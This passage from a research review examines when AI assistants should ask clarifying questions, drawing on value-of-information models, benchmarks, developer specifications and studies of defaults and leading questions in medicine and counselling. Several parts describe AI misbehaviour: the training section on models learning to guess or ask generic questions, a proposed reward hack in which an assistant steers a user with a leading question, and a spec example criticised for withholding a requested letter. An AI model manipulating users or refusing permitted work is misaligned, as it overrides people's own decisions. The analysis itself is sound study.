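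If the model had calculated the value of information perfectly, it would not have kept asking questions that weren't worth asking. The error probably came from its probability estimates, which Dong and colleagues found were less reliable for diseases than for animals. A model that overestimates how much it will learn from an answer will ask too often, even if the formula is sound. The experiments also supplied the questions in advance, so they didn't test whether a model would come up with good ones itself.

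### When people ask

People seem to weigh some of the same things. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, ran two experiments on when people ask for clarification. In the first, 125 participants read scenes such as a customer walking into a bar and asking, "What drinks do you have?" The bar had either four drinks or eight, half of them soft drinks and half cocktails. Participants learned either that customers were equally likely to want each kind or that customers almost certainly wanted one particular kind, and could then list everything, list one kind, or ask what the customer wanted.

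With eight drinks, participants asked more often when they were unsure what the customer wanted. With four, uncertainty made no clear difference to how often they asked, but unsure participants listed all the drinks more often. Listing four drinks takes little effort, so participants could be helpful without knowing the customer's preference.

Tsvilodub and colleagues explain this with expected regret, which is how much worse a person expects their best available action to be than what they would do if they knew everything. This equals the value of a perfect answer. In their model, listing the kind the customer wants is worth 1, listing the wrong kind is worth 0, and listing everything is worth 1 minus the effort. In the fit to participants' choices, that effort was about 0.11 for four drinks and 0.32 for eight. The estimated chance of guessing the wrong kind was 49% when participants were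 unsure and 17% when they were fairly sure.

Using these averages, the best answer without asking and its expected regret are:

| Situation | Best answer without asking | Expected regret | Model's chance of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight drinks, unsure | List everything | 0.32 | 62% |
| Eight drinks, fairly sure | List the likelier kind | 0.17 | 49% |
| Four drinks, unsure | List everything | 0.11 | 44% |
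| Four drinks, fairly sure | List everything | 0.11 | 44% |

The last column comes from a curve that rises smoothly with regret. The model's predictions of how often people asked were more accurate than those of versions that ignored either effort or uncertainty. It did not predict some habits, such as a preference for whichever kind of drink the scene mentioned last.

The second experiment, with 120 participants, tested how people respond to instructions. For example, a friend in a kitchen says, "Get me a pot from the cabinet!", and there are one, two or three closed cabinets. Depending on the scene, a mistake was trivial, such as opening the wrong cabinet, or serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Participants rated how likely they were to act, ask or respond in other ways.

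Adding a second possible action raised the ratings for asking by about 20 points out of 100, but adding a third made no difference. Ratings for acting without asking fell both times. The second drop was about 8 points, though some of it may have come from having three cabinets to choose between. When mistakes were more serious, people were somewhat more likely to ask and less likely to act.

Participants treated any real doubt as a reason to ask, and the size of the doubt made little difference. This is sensible when a friend is in the kitchen and can point to the right cabinet. An assistant that did the same would question nearly every user, because it can rarely be certain what they want. The experiments also didn't vary how much trouble asking caused, so they can't show how quickly people stop asking when questions become a nuisance.

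### REVOIR, step by step

The most detailed attempt to build this reasoning into an assistant is REVOIR, short for Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, published it in September 2026. It needs no extra training, only repeated calls to an ordinary language model. Take a user who asks, "Who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*?", a film with several versions. REVOIR works roughly like this:

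1. The language model lists five things the user might mean, such as the 1947 film or the 1994 remake. It scores how well each fits the conversation, and the program turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.
2. The model drafts an answer and rates it against each possible meaning. The weighted average is the expected result of answering now.
3. The model proposes five questions. For each one, it simulates the reply a user would give under each meaning, updates the weights, drafts a new answer and rates that. The average is the expected result of asking, from which the program subtracts a cost if the messages run over a word limit.
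4. If the best question comes out ahead, the assistant asks it and starts again with the user's real reply. Otherwise it answers.

Suppose a user's question has only two possible meanings, with a 60% chance that they mean the 1947 film and a 40% chance that they mean the remake. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, so naming the 1947 actor now has an expected score of 0.6. Asking "Which version?" first always leads to the right answer. If asking subtracts 0.1 from the score, the assistant still gets 0.9, so it should ask.

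The result changes if the user can correct a wrong answer. The 60% of users whom the assistant reads correctly get the right answer immediately. The other 40% get it after replying "No, the remake", which lowers the value to them by 0.1. Answering first is therefore worth 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.9) = 0.96, which is better than asking, because only the users whom the assistant misread have to reply again, rather than everyone. Earlier methods mostly did not account for this possibility, because they treated the conversation as over once the assistant answered.

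### How well it did

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini both simulated the user and scored the final answers from 0 to 1. These are some of the results with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. In the last column, the simulated user could correct the answer, and corrections are counted together with questions.

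| Method | No corrections: score (questions) | Corrections allowed: score (questions and corrections) |
|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, tightest word limit | 0.537 (1.9) | 0.564 (2.2) |
| REVOIR, best score | 0.553 (5.6) | 0.569 (3.6) |
| Same, but maximising information gained, best score | 0.540 (5.3) | 0.577 (6.9) |
| Asking until fairly certain | 0.522 (3.9) | 0.541 (11.9) |
| ReAct, a standard prompting method | 0.541 (3.8) | 0.568 (5.1) |
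| Never asking | 0.495 (0) | 0.495 (0) |

The scores are close together, partly because there was little room to improve. Even a model that saw the correct answer and only had to rephrase it scored 0.619. The methods differ more clearly in how often they interrupted the user. When corrections were possible, REVOIR nearly matched the best score in the table with about half as many interruptions. It was also the only method that interrupted the user less in total when corrections were possible than when the conversation ended with the answer.

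The second test, ADAPT, was a simulated kitchen in which an assistant prepared meals for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. Using the larger Llama 3.1 70B and examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% of the preferences of users outside those examples, after about two questions. An assistant trained for the task satisfied 43% after nearly ten questions. One that always asked satisfied 51% after 22 questions, and one that never asked satisfied 29%.

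The examples account for some of that lead. Without them, REVOIR satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as always asking but with a tenth of the questions. The program also did better when it estimated the chance of each preference separately. A version that guessed at whole sets of preferences satisfied only 33% to 36% without examples, no better than ordinary prompting. Both versions used the same value-of-information calculation, so that calculation can't explain the improvement by itself.

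Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested whether a model given more time to reason would work out for itself when to ask. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini with ReAct at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" level, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. They suggest that the model used the extra effort mainly to compose a better answer, and little of it to decide whether to ask.

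When asked about Santa, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite named actors from five versions of the story. Its direct answers scored higher than the methods that asked questions, although the scoring didn't penalise length. An assistant can cover several possibilities instead of asking when the user can skim them and pick one. For instance, it could write both a warm and a formal resignation letter, but it can't cover both options when the choice is whether to send one.

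### Can users be relied on to correct mistakes?

REVOIR's results depend on how closely its simulated users resemble real ones. In a small check, nine people read logged conversations and judged whether the final answer would have satisfied them. Their verdicts matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 cases. This is evidence that the simulated users accept answers when real users would. It is much weaker evidence that they reply to questions or write corrections realistically, because the nine people only read finished conversations.

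Tang and colleagues compared real replies with simulated ones in 79 sessions with 19 people. After the assistant proposed a wrong plan, 43% of real people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of a standard simulated user's replies. People may say that a plan won't work without saying why, or may not realise which fact the assistant lacks.

This weakens the case for acting first and waiting to be corrected. In the Santa example, suppose that only 57% of the users who get the wrong answer explain what they meant, and the rest just complain. Answering first is then worth 0.6 + 0.4 × (0.57 − 0.1) = 0.79, so asking, at 0.9, is again better. The comparison is rough, because saying "the remake" is easier than explaining what is wrong with a delivery schedule. Corrections did work reasonably well in the planning sessions, where the share of unworkable plans fell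 from 33% to 8% after up to two revisions. But even an accurate correction comes too late if the assistant has already sent the resignation.

REVOIR is also limited to looking one question ahead. It compares acting now with acting after a single answer, so it can miss a pair of questions that are useful only together. In Tang and colleagues' vehicle task, learning of a 25-minute limit on rides changed the best plan for an assistant that already knew all the other missing facts, but not for one that knew none of them. Likewise, a user's leaving date and the existence of a bonus may matter only when the assistant knows both.

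### Users who differ from the majority

A policy that is best on average can serve unusual users badly. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) study this with a simple model in *When to Ask a Question*. Two groups of users have opposite tastes. For example, one group likes long, polite emails and the other likes short, direct ones. A task involves *n* choices, such as whether to open with a greeting. Each user has their group's usual preference on every choice, except that each preference has some chance of flipping at random.

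The assistant knows how common each group is but not which group a user belongs to. It asks about *k* of the choices and guesses the rest. If *w* of its guesses are wrong, the user's utility is:

utility = *n* − *k* − *w*

The user loses one point for each question and gains one point for each choice that comes out right. So asking about the greeting is worthwhile only if the answer also helps the assistant guess the other choices.

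Suppose 90% of users like long emails and no preferences flip at random. One question then reveals everything about a user. If the assistant asks nothing, its best policy is to write everyone a long email. With 6 choices and with 30, the results are:

| | Majority user | Minority user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 choices, no question | 6 | 0 | 5.4 |
| 6 choices, one question | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 30 choices, no question | 30 | 0 | 27 |
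| 30 choices, one question | 29 | 29 | 29 |

With 6 choices, asking nothing gives the higher average, but everyone in the minority gets an email that is entirely wrong. With 30, a wrong guess about someone's group makes so much of the email wrong that asking a question gives the higher average. Random exceptions make questions less useful because one answer then reveals less about the other preferences. If every preference is close to a coin toss, the assistant does best on average by asking nothing, whatever the sizes of the groups.

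Like the threshold formula, an average doesn't reflect who bears the losses. Park and colleagues address this by giving extra weight to users who do badly. In the case with 6 choices, asking one question lowers each majority user's utility by one point and raises each minority user's by five. Even a modest adjustment changes the result in favor of asking. If each user counts by the square root of their utility, asking nothing scores 0.9 × √6 = 2.20 and asking once scores √5 = 2.24.

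In the model, as fairness to badly served users gets more weight, the best number of questions rises at first, then falls back to zero. When preferences can flip at random, some user may still dislike every remaining guess, however many questions the assistant has asked. Asking about everything doesn't help either, because the effort of each question subtracts one point, which cancels the whole benefit and leaves every user with zero.

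That last result depends on how many points are deducted for each question. Park and colleagues also used data on how 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi, and deducted 0.3 points per question. The best number of questions rose from 4 to 9 and then to all 10 as they put more weight on users who did badly. With that deduction, someone who answered ten questions still kept 10 − (10 × 0.3) = 7 points.

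In the model, the assistant knows how common each taste is. In practice, it may know least about unusual users, and might not think of the question that would reveal what they want. The model also treats a question as the same burden for everyone. Someone who types with difficulty or is writing in a second language may find it harder to answer, and may be more likely to want something unusual.

### Intents that change when someone asks

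In all these calculations, what the user wants is fixed before the assistant asks. In REVOIR, the user has an intent from the start, and questions and corrections only reveal it. Park's users have a full set of preferences before they type anything. The customer in the bar already wants either a cocktail or a soft drink.

If a question takes no time or effort and changes only what the assistant knows, asking it can't make the expected outcome worse, because the assistant can ignore the answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove a version of this result from decision theory. It may not apply to a question about resigning, because being asked may also change the user.

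Suppose that one in fifty settled users starts to doubt the decision when the assistant asks if they are sure, and so stays in a miserable job. If that outcome is a loss of 40 and the chance that the user is settled is 0.9, the expected harm of asking is 0.9 × 0.02 × 40 = 0.72. This reduces the value of the question in the resignation case from 1.2 to 0.48, just below its cost of 0.5, so the assistant should no longer ask.

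The calculation fits a user with an unformed stance even less well. If they answer "Yes, send it", the formula counts the reply as evidence that they had probably already decided, when they may have decided only on reading the question. It also assigns no value to helping someone make up their mind. Asking whether they have thought about the bonus may tell the assistant little about what they want, but it could lead them to consider for the first time what leaving this week would cost them.

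## Do present assistants ask when they should?

Developers decide how readily their assistants should ask, and train them accordingly. Some publish the rules they use. Researchers have begun to measure how often models notice missing information, whether they ask for it, and whether the answer helps.

### What developers tell their assistants

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company's models should behave. It directs them to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, much as Horvitz proposed in 1999. A model should first look for the missing information in the conversation, in files or on the web. If it is still unsure, it should usually attempt the task anyway and tell the user what further information would help. It should hold off only when a wrong guess would do too much harm or the task is too unclear to attempt.

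If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the assistant should list those in Rochester, New York, and offer to cover a different Rochester. But if a user asks for the roster of "the giants", the assistant should ask which team they mean, because the name could refer to any of three sports teams. It can skip the question if it has stored that the user supports the San Francisco team. Presumably the assistant should guess in the first case and ask in the second because Rochester, New York, is much more likely to be right than any one of the teams.

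When a model has no other information, OpenAI wants it to assume that the user's goals resemble those of "an average, reasonable human being". This predicts one person's goals from those of people in general, so it is wrong for people with unusual wishes, as in Park, Donahue and Raghavan's model of email preferences.

The rules are stricter when a model can act. If a user asks it to delete old promotional emails, it should offer to archive them instead, so the user can recover any it removes by mistake. Before booking a business trip, it should list the dates, hotel area and budget, and get approval for the whole plan at once. OpenAI warns that asking people to approve every trivial step could train them to approve everything automatically.

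A model may point out that a request conflicts with the user's long-term goals, but once the user understands the concern, the model should respect their decision. It shouldn't flatter users or change its factual answers to match their opinions.

OpenAI illustrates the point about long-term goals with a resignation letter. A user who is tired of missing promotions says they are quitting tomorrow and asks for a professional letter. In the approved reply, the model recalls that the user is saving for a home and wants a stable income. It warns that quitting with no other income could delay the down payment and suggests alternatives before drafting anything. OpenAI considers it a violation to simply supply the letter.

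The reminder about the down payment is useful because it gives the user a specific reason to reconsider. Holding back the letter is harder to defend, since a draft is easy to discard and OpenAI's rule on clarifying questions favours starting work while asking. As printed, the approved reply doesn't ask whether the user has another job. Someone who signed a contract for a new job last week would have to say so to get the letter they had already asked for. Providing the letter, with a sentence about the down payment above it, would probably be better for both settled and unsettled users.

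That text dates from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later updates, in December 2025 and August 2026, which mainly concern teenagers, false premises and how models describe their own limits. OpenAI announced no change to the rules on clarifying questions.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) plays a similar role for the company's Claude models and is used in their training. It relies less on sample replies and more on the model's judgement. Claude should interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and should respect people's right to make decisions that are theirs to make. Like OpenAI, Anthropic rules out flattery.

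The two companies differ more on long tasks and on well-being. OpenAI wants the user and the model to agree in advance on what the model may do, and forbids the model to go further even for the user's benefit. Anthropic puts more weight on the time people lose when a model stops to wait for them, so it wants Claude to look for ways to keep working in the meantime, but to take special care before destructive actions. Anthropic also asks Claude to care about users' long-term well-being, which is a broader reason to question a decision than OpenAI's instruction to point out conflicts with the user's own goals.

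OpenAI tested how well its models follow the Model Spec, its rules for their behavior, using 596 short conversations that covered 225 parts of the document, with GPT-5 Thinking as the grader (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). Compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures are weak evidence of whether the models ask when they should, because the test averaged fewer than three conversations per rule and didn't score clarifying questions separately. It also left out tasks in which a model acts for the user, where a wrong guess can do the most damage.

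### How often models ask, and what they gain

Most clarification benchmarks withhold information from the model and check whether it finds out, as Tang and colleagues did with their planning tasks. More recent experiments, mostly on small models, suggest that models often fail to ask and that many of their questions are poor.

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, October 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, on requests for images with between 1 and 15 details missing. The model recovered 14.8% of the missing details when it had to guess, and 27.7% when it had to ask one question per missing detail and a simulated user answered them all. Perfect questions could have recovered everything, so most of its questions were wasted. When the model could choose whether to ask, it rarely did.

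Asking poor questions can be worse than not asking at all. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) modified τ-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent uses software tools to serve simulated customers of a shop or an airline. They made the customers' instructions vague and added a second model, the clarifier, which could ask the customer a question after each tool call. An untrained clarifier intervened about four times per task, and the average success rate fell slightly, from 15.4% to 14.9%.

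A model should also ask less when questions cost more. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, tested this in September 2026 with a simulated robot arm that had failed at a task, for example by dropping an object. Six open models that can interpret images had to find the cause. They could act on their own diagnosis or ask a person, and the costs, measured in retries, were:

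- right repair: 1
- wrong repair: 11, including undoing it and starting again
- question: 3, plus the cost of the repair that follows

The person, whom a script simulated, named the true cause 80% of the time, gave an unhelpful reply 15% of the time and named a wrong cause 5% of the time. After an unhelpful reply, the robot had to rely on its own diagnosis. For a robot whose diagnosis is right 40% of the time, the expected costs are:

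- act: (0.4 × 1) + (0.6 × 11) = 7.0
- ask: 3 + (0.8 × 1) + (0.15 × 7.0) + (0.05 × 11) = 5.4

This robot should ask. A robot that is right 80% of the time should act, because the loss from acting is 3.0 and the loss from asking is 4.8. The two losses are equal when the robot is right about 59% of the time. If the penalty for a question is only 1, the robot should ask unless it is right at least 82% of the time. If the penalty is 10, it should never ask.

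A fourfold change in the penalty for asking a question made no difference to how often the models asked. Their stated confidence didn't predict whether they were right, so a rule such as "ask when you feel unsure" wouldn't have helped. Pathak and Krishna recommend deciding whether to ask based on accuracy that developers have measured beforehand.

The layout of the prompt did have a large effect on a different choice, in which the models had to pick a cause from a list that included "cannot be determined". In three of the six combinations of model and failure type tested, moving that option from last place to first cut its use from 78–100% to 0–6%. A model may therefore choose "cannot be determined" only because of where it appears in the list.

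Asking helped when the models did it. From the camera images alone, they diagnosed failures no better than always naming the most common cause would. When they asked, the four models with usable data on asking were right 70% to 81% of the time, about as often as the person who answered their questions.

Sometimes the robot could do better by checking its sensors than by asking. The camera showed little about why an object had slipped, but the force sensors in the robot's wrist and gripper identified the cause almost perfectly. When the researchers gave the models those readings as ten lines of text, four of the six did better than always guessing the most common cause, which none had done before. Similarly, an assistant with access to a user's email may not need to ask about another job if there is a signed contract in the inbox, but the user may not expect the assistant to look there.

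These robot models were small, and the leading assistants may do better. But the REVOIR experiments with GPT-5.4-mini showed that reasoning for longer doesn't reliably fix the problem.

### Why training favours guessing

Developers usually teach a model which replies are better by having people or another model compare them. Suppose a user asks for a resignation letter without giving a leaving date. One reply is a polished letter with two weeks' notice, and the other is "When is your last day?" A rater who sees only these two replies will probably prefer the letter, because the question looks like an unfinished answer. The letter is wrong if the user's contract requires four weeks' notice, but the rater can't know that and never sees the user come back to complain. After many such ratings, the model learns to guess missing details rather than ask about them.

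Ratings also affect the questions models do ask. Deng and colleagues argue that raters tend to reward fluent text and overlook how much a question would reveal, so models ask safe, generic questions. "Could you tell me more about what you're looking for?" is polite and fits any conversation, but it leaves the user to work out what the assistant doesn't know.

They tested this by training the clarifier in two ways. In one version, another language model judged the quality of each question. In the other, the reward depended on how much the customer's answer helped the clarifier predict what the customer wanted:

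reward = log-probability of the true goal after the answer − log-probability of the true goal before the question

Both terms are averages per token (a word or piece of a word), so that long goals don't count for more than short ones. If the clarifier gave every token of the goal a probability of 0.5 before the exchange and 0.6 after it, the reward would be ln 0.6 − ln 0.5 = 0.18. The reward was zero if the clarifier didn't ask, and negative if the exchange made the true goal less likely.

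The simulated customer also gave information only when a question was specific and relevant. If it had described its whole goal in reply to any question, a vague question would have revealed as much as a precise one.

| Clarifier | Shop: tasks completed | Airline: tasks completed | Times it stepped in |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 |
| Trained on a judge's ratings | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 |
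| Trained on information gained | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 |

Both clarifiers were trained only on shop tasks, where they did equally well. On the airline tasks, which were new to them, the one trained on ratings did much worse than no clarifier at all. There were only 50 airline tasks, so the difference between 8.0% and 17.3% is about five tasks, and the result needs repeating on a larger set. Across five agents, the clarifier trained on information gain raised the success rate slightly, by 3.7%, and added only 0.3 steps per task on average.

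Commercial pressure may also favour fewer questions. OpenAI advertised GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026 as needing "less back and forth". It can show its plan before it starts work, so the user can redirect it partway through. This is often better than a question for someone watching the screen, because they don't have to reply if the plan is right, but it doesn't help someone who has left an agent to work unattended.

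### Training on simulated later turns

Developers can also judge a clarifying question by what happens after the model asks it. M R and colleagues describe an earlier method by Zhang and colleagues that does this for a single question. Several simulated users send the same ambiguous request but mean different things by it. Each user answers a question the model might ask, and the model then replies to that user. Training favours the question that best helps the model work out what each user meant.

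For the resignation letter, one simulated user might have to give two weeks' notice and another four. The polished letter assumes two weeks, so it suits only the first user. Asking "When is your last day?" leads to a correct letter for both, so the question scores higher than the polished letter with these simulated users, though it would score lower in a direct comparison.

M R and colleagues extend the idea to whole conversations. They start from detailed descriptions of photographs, so they know exactly what each request leaves out:

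1. A language model splits a description into separate details, such as the colour of a car. The program hides some of them, and another model rewrites the rest as an ordinary request.
2. The assistant asks one question for each hidden detail. A simulated user, who has the full description, answers only what the assistant asks and volunteers nothing.
3. The assistant writes its own full description of the image. A judge checks how many of the hidden details appear in it, and that share is the assistant's reward.
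4. The assistant attempts the same request 32 times. Training makes the behaviour in above-average attempts more likely and the behaviour in below-average attempts less likely.

If the 32 attempts recover half the hidden details on average, an attempt that recovers three-quarters scores 0.75 − 0.5 = +0.25. Details that are easy to guess add little to this score, because nearly every attempt recovers them and that raises the average. The assistant scores well mainly by asking questions that reveal details it could not have guessed.

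| Hidden details recovered | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 14.8% | 13.6% |
| One question per hidden detail | 27.7% | 78.2% |

After training, asking the same number of questions added about 65 percentage points instead of 13, but the assistant was no better at guessing.

The comparison slightly overstates the trained assistant's advantage, because its questions were 22 to 37 words longer and drew longer answers. When the assistant could choose how much to ask, training raised recovery by 45 to 58 points. The advantage fell to 6 to 17 points after M R and colleagues adjusted for the number of questions and the length of the messages, so much of the improvement came from asking more and getting fuller answers. This still helps a user who wants the right image, but it takes some of their time.

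This training also doesn't teach an assistant when to ask, because the number of questions was fixed and the reward included no penalty for using the user's time. When the trained assistants could decide when to stop asking, they stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 points less.

M R and colleagues also trained a version on simulated users who could stop answering at any point, in the hope that it would learn to ask the most valuable questions first. With these impatient users, it recovered 65.9% of the details, slightly less than the 69.1% recovered by the version trained on patient users.

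### How people respond to questions

Better questions may lead people to answer fewer of them. M R and colleagues also tested their assistant on 76 people, each of whom tried to recreate six pictures. Participants wrote a request, answered questions for as long as they liked, up to 15, and then saw the image. On average, in each round:

| | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
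| Words exchanged | 195 | 267 |
| Time taken | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in similarity to the target description | 0.018 | 0.035 |

The trained assistant roughly doubled the improvement while asking fewer questions and taking less time, although participants read and wrote more. Both gains are small on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, partly because participants had already written detailed requests, typically about 74 words long. The study didn't establish whether participants were happier with the images.

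M R and colleagues suggest that people stop answering once they feel they have got the important things across. If so, a long exchange can be a sign that the assistant is asking the wrong questions. A developer who judged how much people liked being asked by the number of answers they gave would have chosen the worse assistant. Participants were paid and offered a bonus for good results, so ordinary users may give up sooner.

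### Details of a task and questions of value

In all these experiments, the missing information is a detail of a task, and someone already knows it. The simulated customer has a goal, the person helping the robot knows why it failed, and participants can look at the target picture at any time. M R and colleagues acknowledge that people's preferences are often uncertain or still changing, and that the experimental results may not apply in those cases.

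An assistant could do well on all these tests and still fail to notice that a user who asks for a resignation letter hasn't decided to resign. The evidence on indecision, such as Bak and Chin's 2024 test of chatbots, is older and more limited.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* does touch on questions of value. In one example, a user whose feelings have changed wonders whether a relationship is over. The approved reply invites them to think back to when things started to change. OpenAI rejects a reply that tells them to move on, because it answers the question for them. The approved question helps the user think even if the assistant learns nothing from the answer, a benefit that none of the rewards described above would account for.

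Researchers could adapt these methods to test whether an assistant can tell settled users from unsettled ones. Two simulated users could send the same request for a resignation letter, one after signing a contract elsewhere and the other straight after a bad meeting. The assistant would do well if it asked a question that revealed this difference, then wrote the letter for the first user and helped the second think through the decision.

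A user with an unformed stance is harder to simulate, because there is no hidden answer for the assistant to recover. If a developer treats the user's eventual choice as the correct answer, an assistant could earn a high reward by asking a leading question such as "You've had enough of that place, haven't you?", since a user who says yes and resigns has become easy to predict.

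## How can a question be put without shaping the answer?

Most people would recognise "You've had enough of that place, haven't you?" as a leading question. Answers also depend on things few people notice, such as which option comes first or which box on a form is already marked. Researchers have measured these effects in decisions as serious as whether to accept life support.

### Forms with the answers filled in

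An advance directive records what treatment a person would want if they became too ill to say. In *Default Options in Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*, Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) gave real directives to 132 outpatients in Philadelphia with incurable chest diseases such as lung cancer. Each patient received one of three versions at random. One already had crosses beside the goal of relieving pain and suffering and beside refusals of five treatments, such as a feeding tube. Another had crosses beside the goal of extending life and beside acceptance of the same treatments. The third was blank. The researchers showed patients how to cross out any answer and initial a different one.

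The results for the 94 patients in the main analysis were:

| | Comfort marked | Nothing marked | Longer life marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose comfort as the overall goal | 77% | 61% | 43% |
| Refused a feeding tube | 54% | 45% | 26% |
| Refused resuscitation | 42% | 32% | 20% |

Differences for the other three treatments pointed the same way but could have been chance.

The 34-point gap in the first row suggests that about a third of these patients would have recorded a different goal if they had received the opposite form. The true effect may be smaller, because more than a quarter of the patients never returned a form. When Halpern and colleagues counted those patients as not choosing comfort, the gap shrank to 19 points.

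An investigator later phoned the patients, explained how the forms differed, read their choices back and offered them the chance to change. Two of 95 wanted to reconsider. One only named a different person to make decisions for him, and the other never sent in a new form. Patients in all three groups were about equally satisfied with their planning two months later.

Halpern and colleagues conclude that many seriously ill patients have no deep-seated preferences about care at the end of life. That may be right, but the phone call is weak evidence for it. Two witnesses or a notary had already signed each form, so changing it would have taken some trouble, and a patient might have been reluctant to admit to a researcher that they had chosen an option because it was already marked on the form.

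A larger trial, *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020), enrolled 515 seriously ill patients at 20 clinics. Among the 264 who returned valid forms, 63.5% chose comfort when that option was already marked, 49.5% when nothing was marked and 37.5% when longer life was marked. Neither default reduced the time patients spent out of hospital, and the groups didn't differ in where they died or how often they entered intensive care. The defaults changed what patients wrote but apparently not the care they received, perhaps because doctors and relatives discussed the choice again when treatment had to be decided. If an assistant sends a resignation as soon as the user says yes, there is no time for a second discussion.

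Defaults also influence choices where people start from different preferences. In *Structuring healthcare advance directives*, a study of Chinese patients with advanced cancer, only 16.3% chose comfort care on a form with no default. When the form had comfort care preselected, 32.6% chose it.

### Does a warning help?

One obvious remedy is to tell people about the default. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, tried this with hypothetical directives and a well-educated group of volunteers. They warned some participants before they filled in the form. They told the others afterwards, then gave them a form with no default and let them choose again. Averaged over five treatments, the share who refused treatment was:

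| | Refusal marked | Acceptance marked | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 46.9% | 30.2% | 17 points |
| Warning beforehand | 50.7% | 41.2% | 10 points |
| Told afterwards, then chose again | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11 points |

The warning removed less than half of the effect. Participants also knew that other people had received the opposite default, so they had little reason to read their own default as advice.

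The defaults did not change participants' overall goal. More than three-quarters chose comfort whichever version they had, and Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that these participants had firmer preferences than the patients in earlier research. Halpern and colleagues describe another default that people resisted. When the US government introduced drug insurance for older people, the default plan had a $250 annual deductible, and most people chose a plan with none. A default in an assistant's question will therefore probably have little effect on users with a settled stance and more on those without one.

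Asking people to think harder before they answer may not make up for a slanted question either. *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support* compared seriously ill hospital patients who had to answer on instinct with others whom the researchers encouraged to deliberate. The two groups' choices about life support didn't differ in any of four scenarios.

People also tend to choose whichever option comes first. The blank form in Halpern's trial listed comfort first, so even the 61% may be too high. An assistant could alternate between "Have you decided, or are you still thinking?" and "Are you still thinking, or have you decided?" The errors would roughly cancel out across users, but each user would still get a question that favors one answer.

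### Answering to please

People sometimes say what they think the questioner wants to hear. In the study by Boersma and colleagues, every patient had a treatment preference after seeing the surgeon, but some may have repeated the surgeon's recommendation. The totals partly fit that explanation. After the visit, 25 patients wanted no treatment beyond reassurance, and the surgeons planned no treatment for 27. The numbers of patients who wanted injections or surgery were also close to the surgeons' plans. But surgeons gave 37 patients a treatment such as a brace, a cast or medication, and only 8 said they wanted one.

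Totals can't show whether individual patients agreed with their own surgeons, or which of them had persuaded the other. A patient who learns from a surgeon that a sore shoulder will heal without treatment has a good reason to stop wanting an injection, but would give the same answer as a patient who agrees with the surgeon only to be polite.

Wording can suggest an answer even when nobody has recommended one. Boersma and colleagues cite an experiment on treating a broken shinbone, in which people leaned towards answers proposed in the question and towards what other patients had reportedly chosen. They also cite a study in which people were more likely to want robotic surgery when its novelty was stressed. Neutral language reduced the effect.

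Counsellors can also produce agreement by asking leading questions. For *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* (2020), Dobber, Latour and colleagues analysed 66 recorded sessions with 14 patients who had schizophrenia or a related disorder and had relapsed after stopping their medication. One therapist asked, "You're sleeping well, aren't you, on these medications?" The researchers considered agreement with questions like this too artificial to count as a sign of motivation.

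Better questions also steered the conversation. When therapists asked about taking the medication, or reflected back what a patient had said about it, the patient's next remark favoured taking it about 70% of the time. *The Language of Change Among Individuals With Mild Intellectual Disability* similarly found that, in treatment for drug and alcohol problems, questions about changing drew remarks in favour of change and questions about not changing drew remarks against it.

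Someone who is asked for reasons to take a medicine will naturally give some, and not necessarily to flatter the person asking. So if an assistant asks, "What are you most looking forward to about leaving?", a cheerful list shows very little about whether the user has decided to leave.

### The urge to put people right

A helper who thinks someone is making a mistake usually wants to say so. Miller and Rollnick (2013), in *Conversations about Change*, call this urge the "righting reflex". They developed motivational interviewing partly in reaction to addiction clinics where staff confronted patients and then complained that the patients were in denial.

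Their explanation is that an ambivalent person already knows the arguments on both sides. If the helper argues for one side, the person tends to argue for the other, often beginning with "Yes, but". People also learn what they think partly by hearing themselves talk, so each reply can strengthen the position the helper wanted to weaken.

Suppose a user who is torn about resigning asks an assistant for a resignation letter. The assistant replies that leaving without another job is risky and that the user should think about their pension. The user already had those worries, but answers that the pension is small and the manager will never change. After two more exchanges like this, the user may have talked themselves into leaving.

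Miller and Rollnick illustrate the effect with an exercise they use in training. One person describes a change they are unsure about, and a partner tells them why and how to make it. The trainers' impression is that perhaps one person in 20 finds this helpful, and most feel annoyed, judged or discouraged. Miller and Rose's *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* describes better evidence, from a trial in which problem drinkers received feedback about their drinking. The same counsellors confronted some clients, chosen at random, and listened reflectively to the rest. The clients they listened to spoke in favour of change about twice as much as those they confronted, and resisted about half as much.

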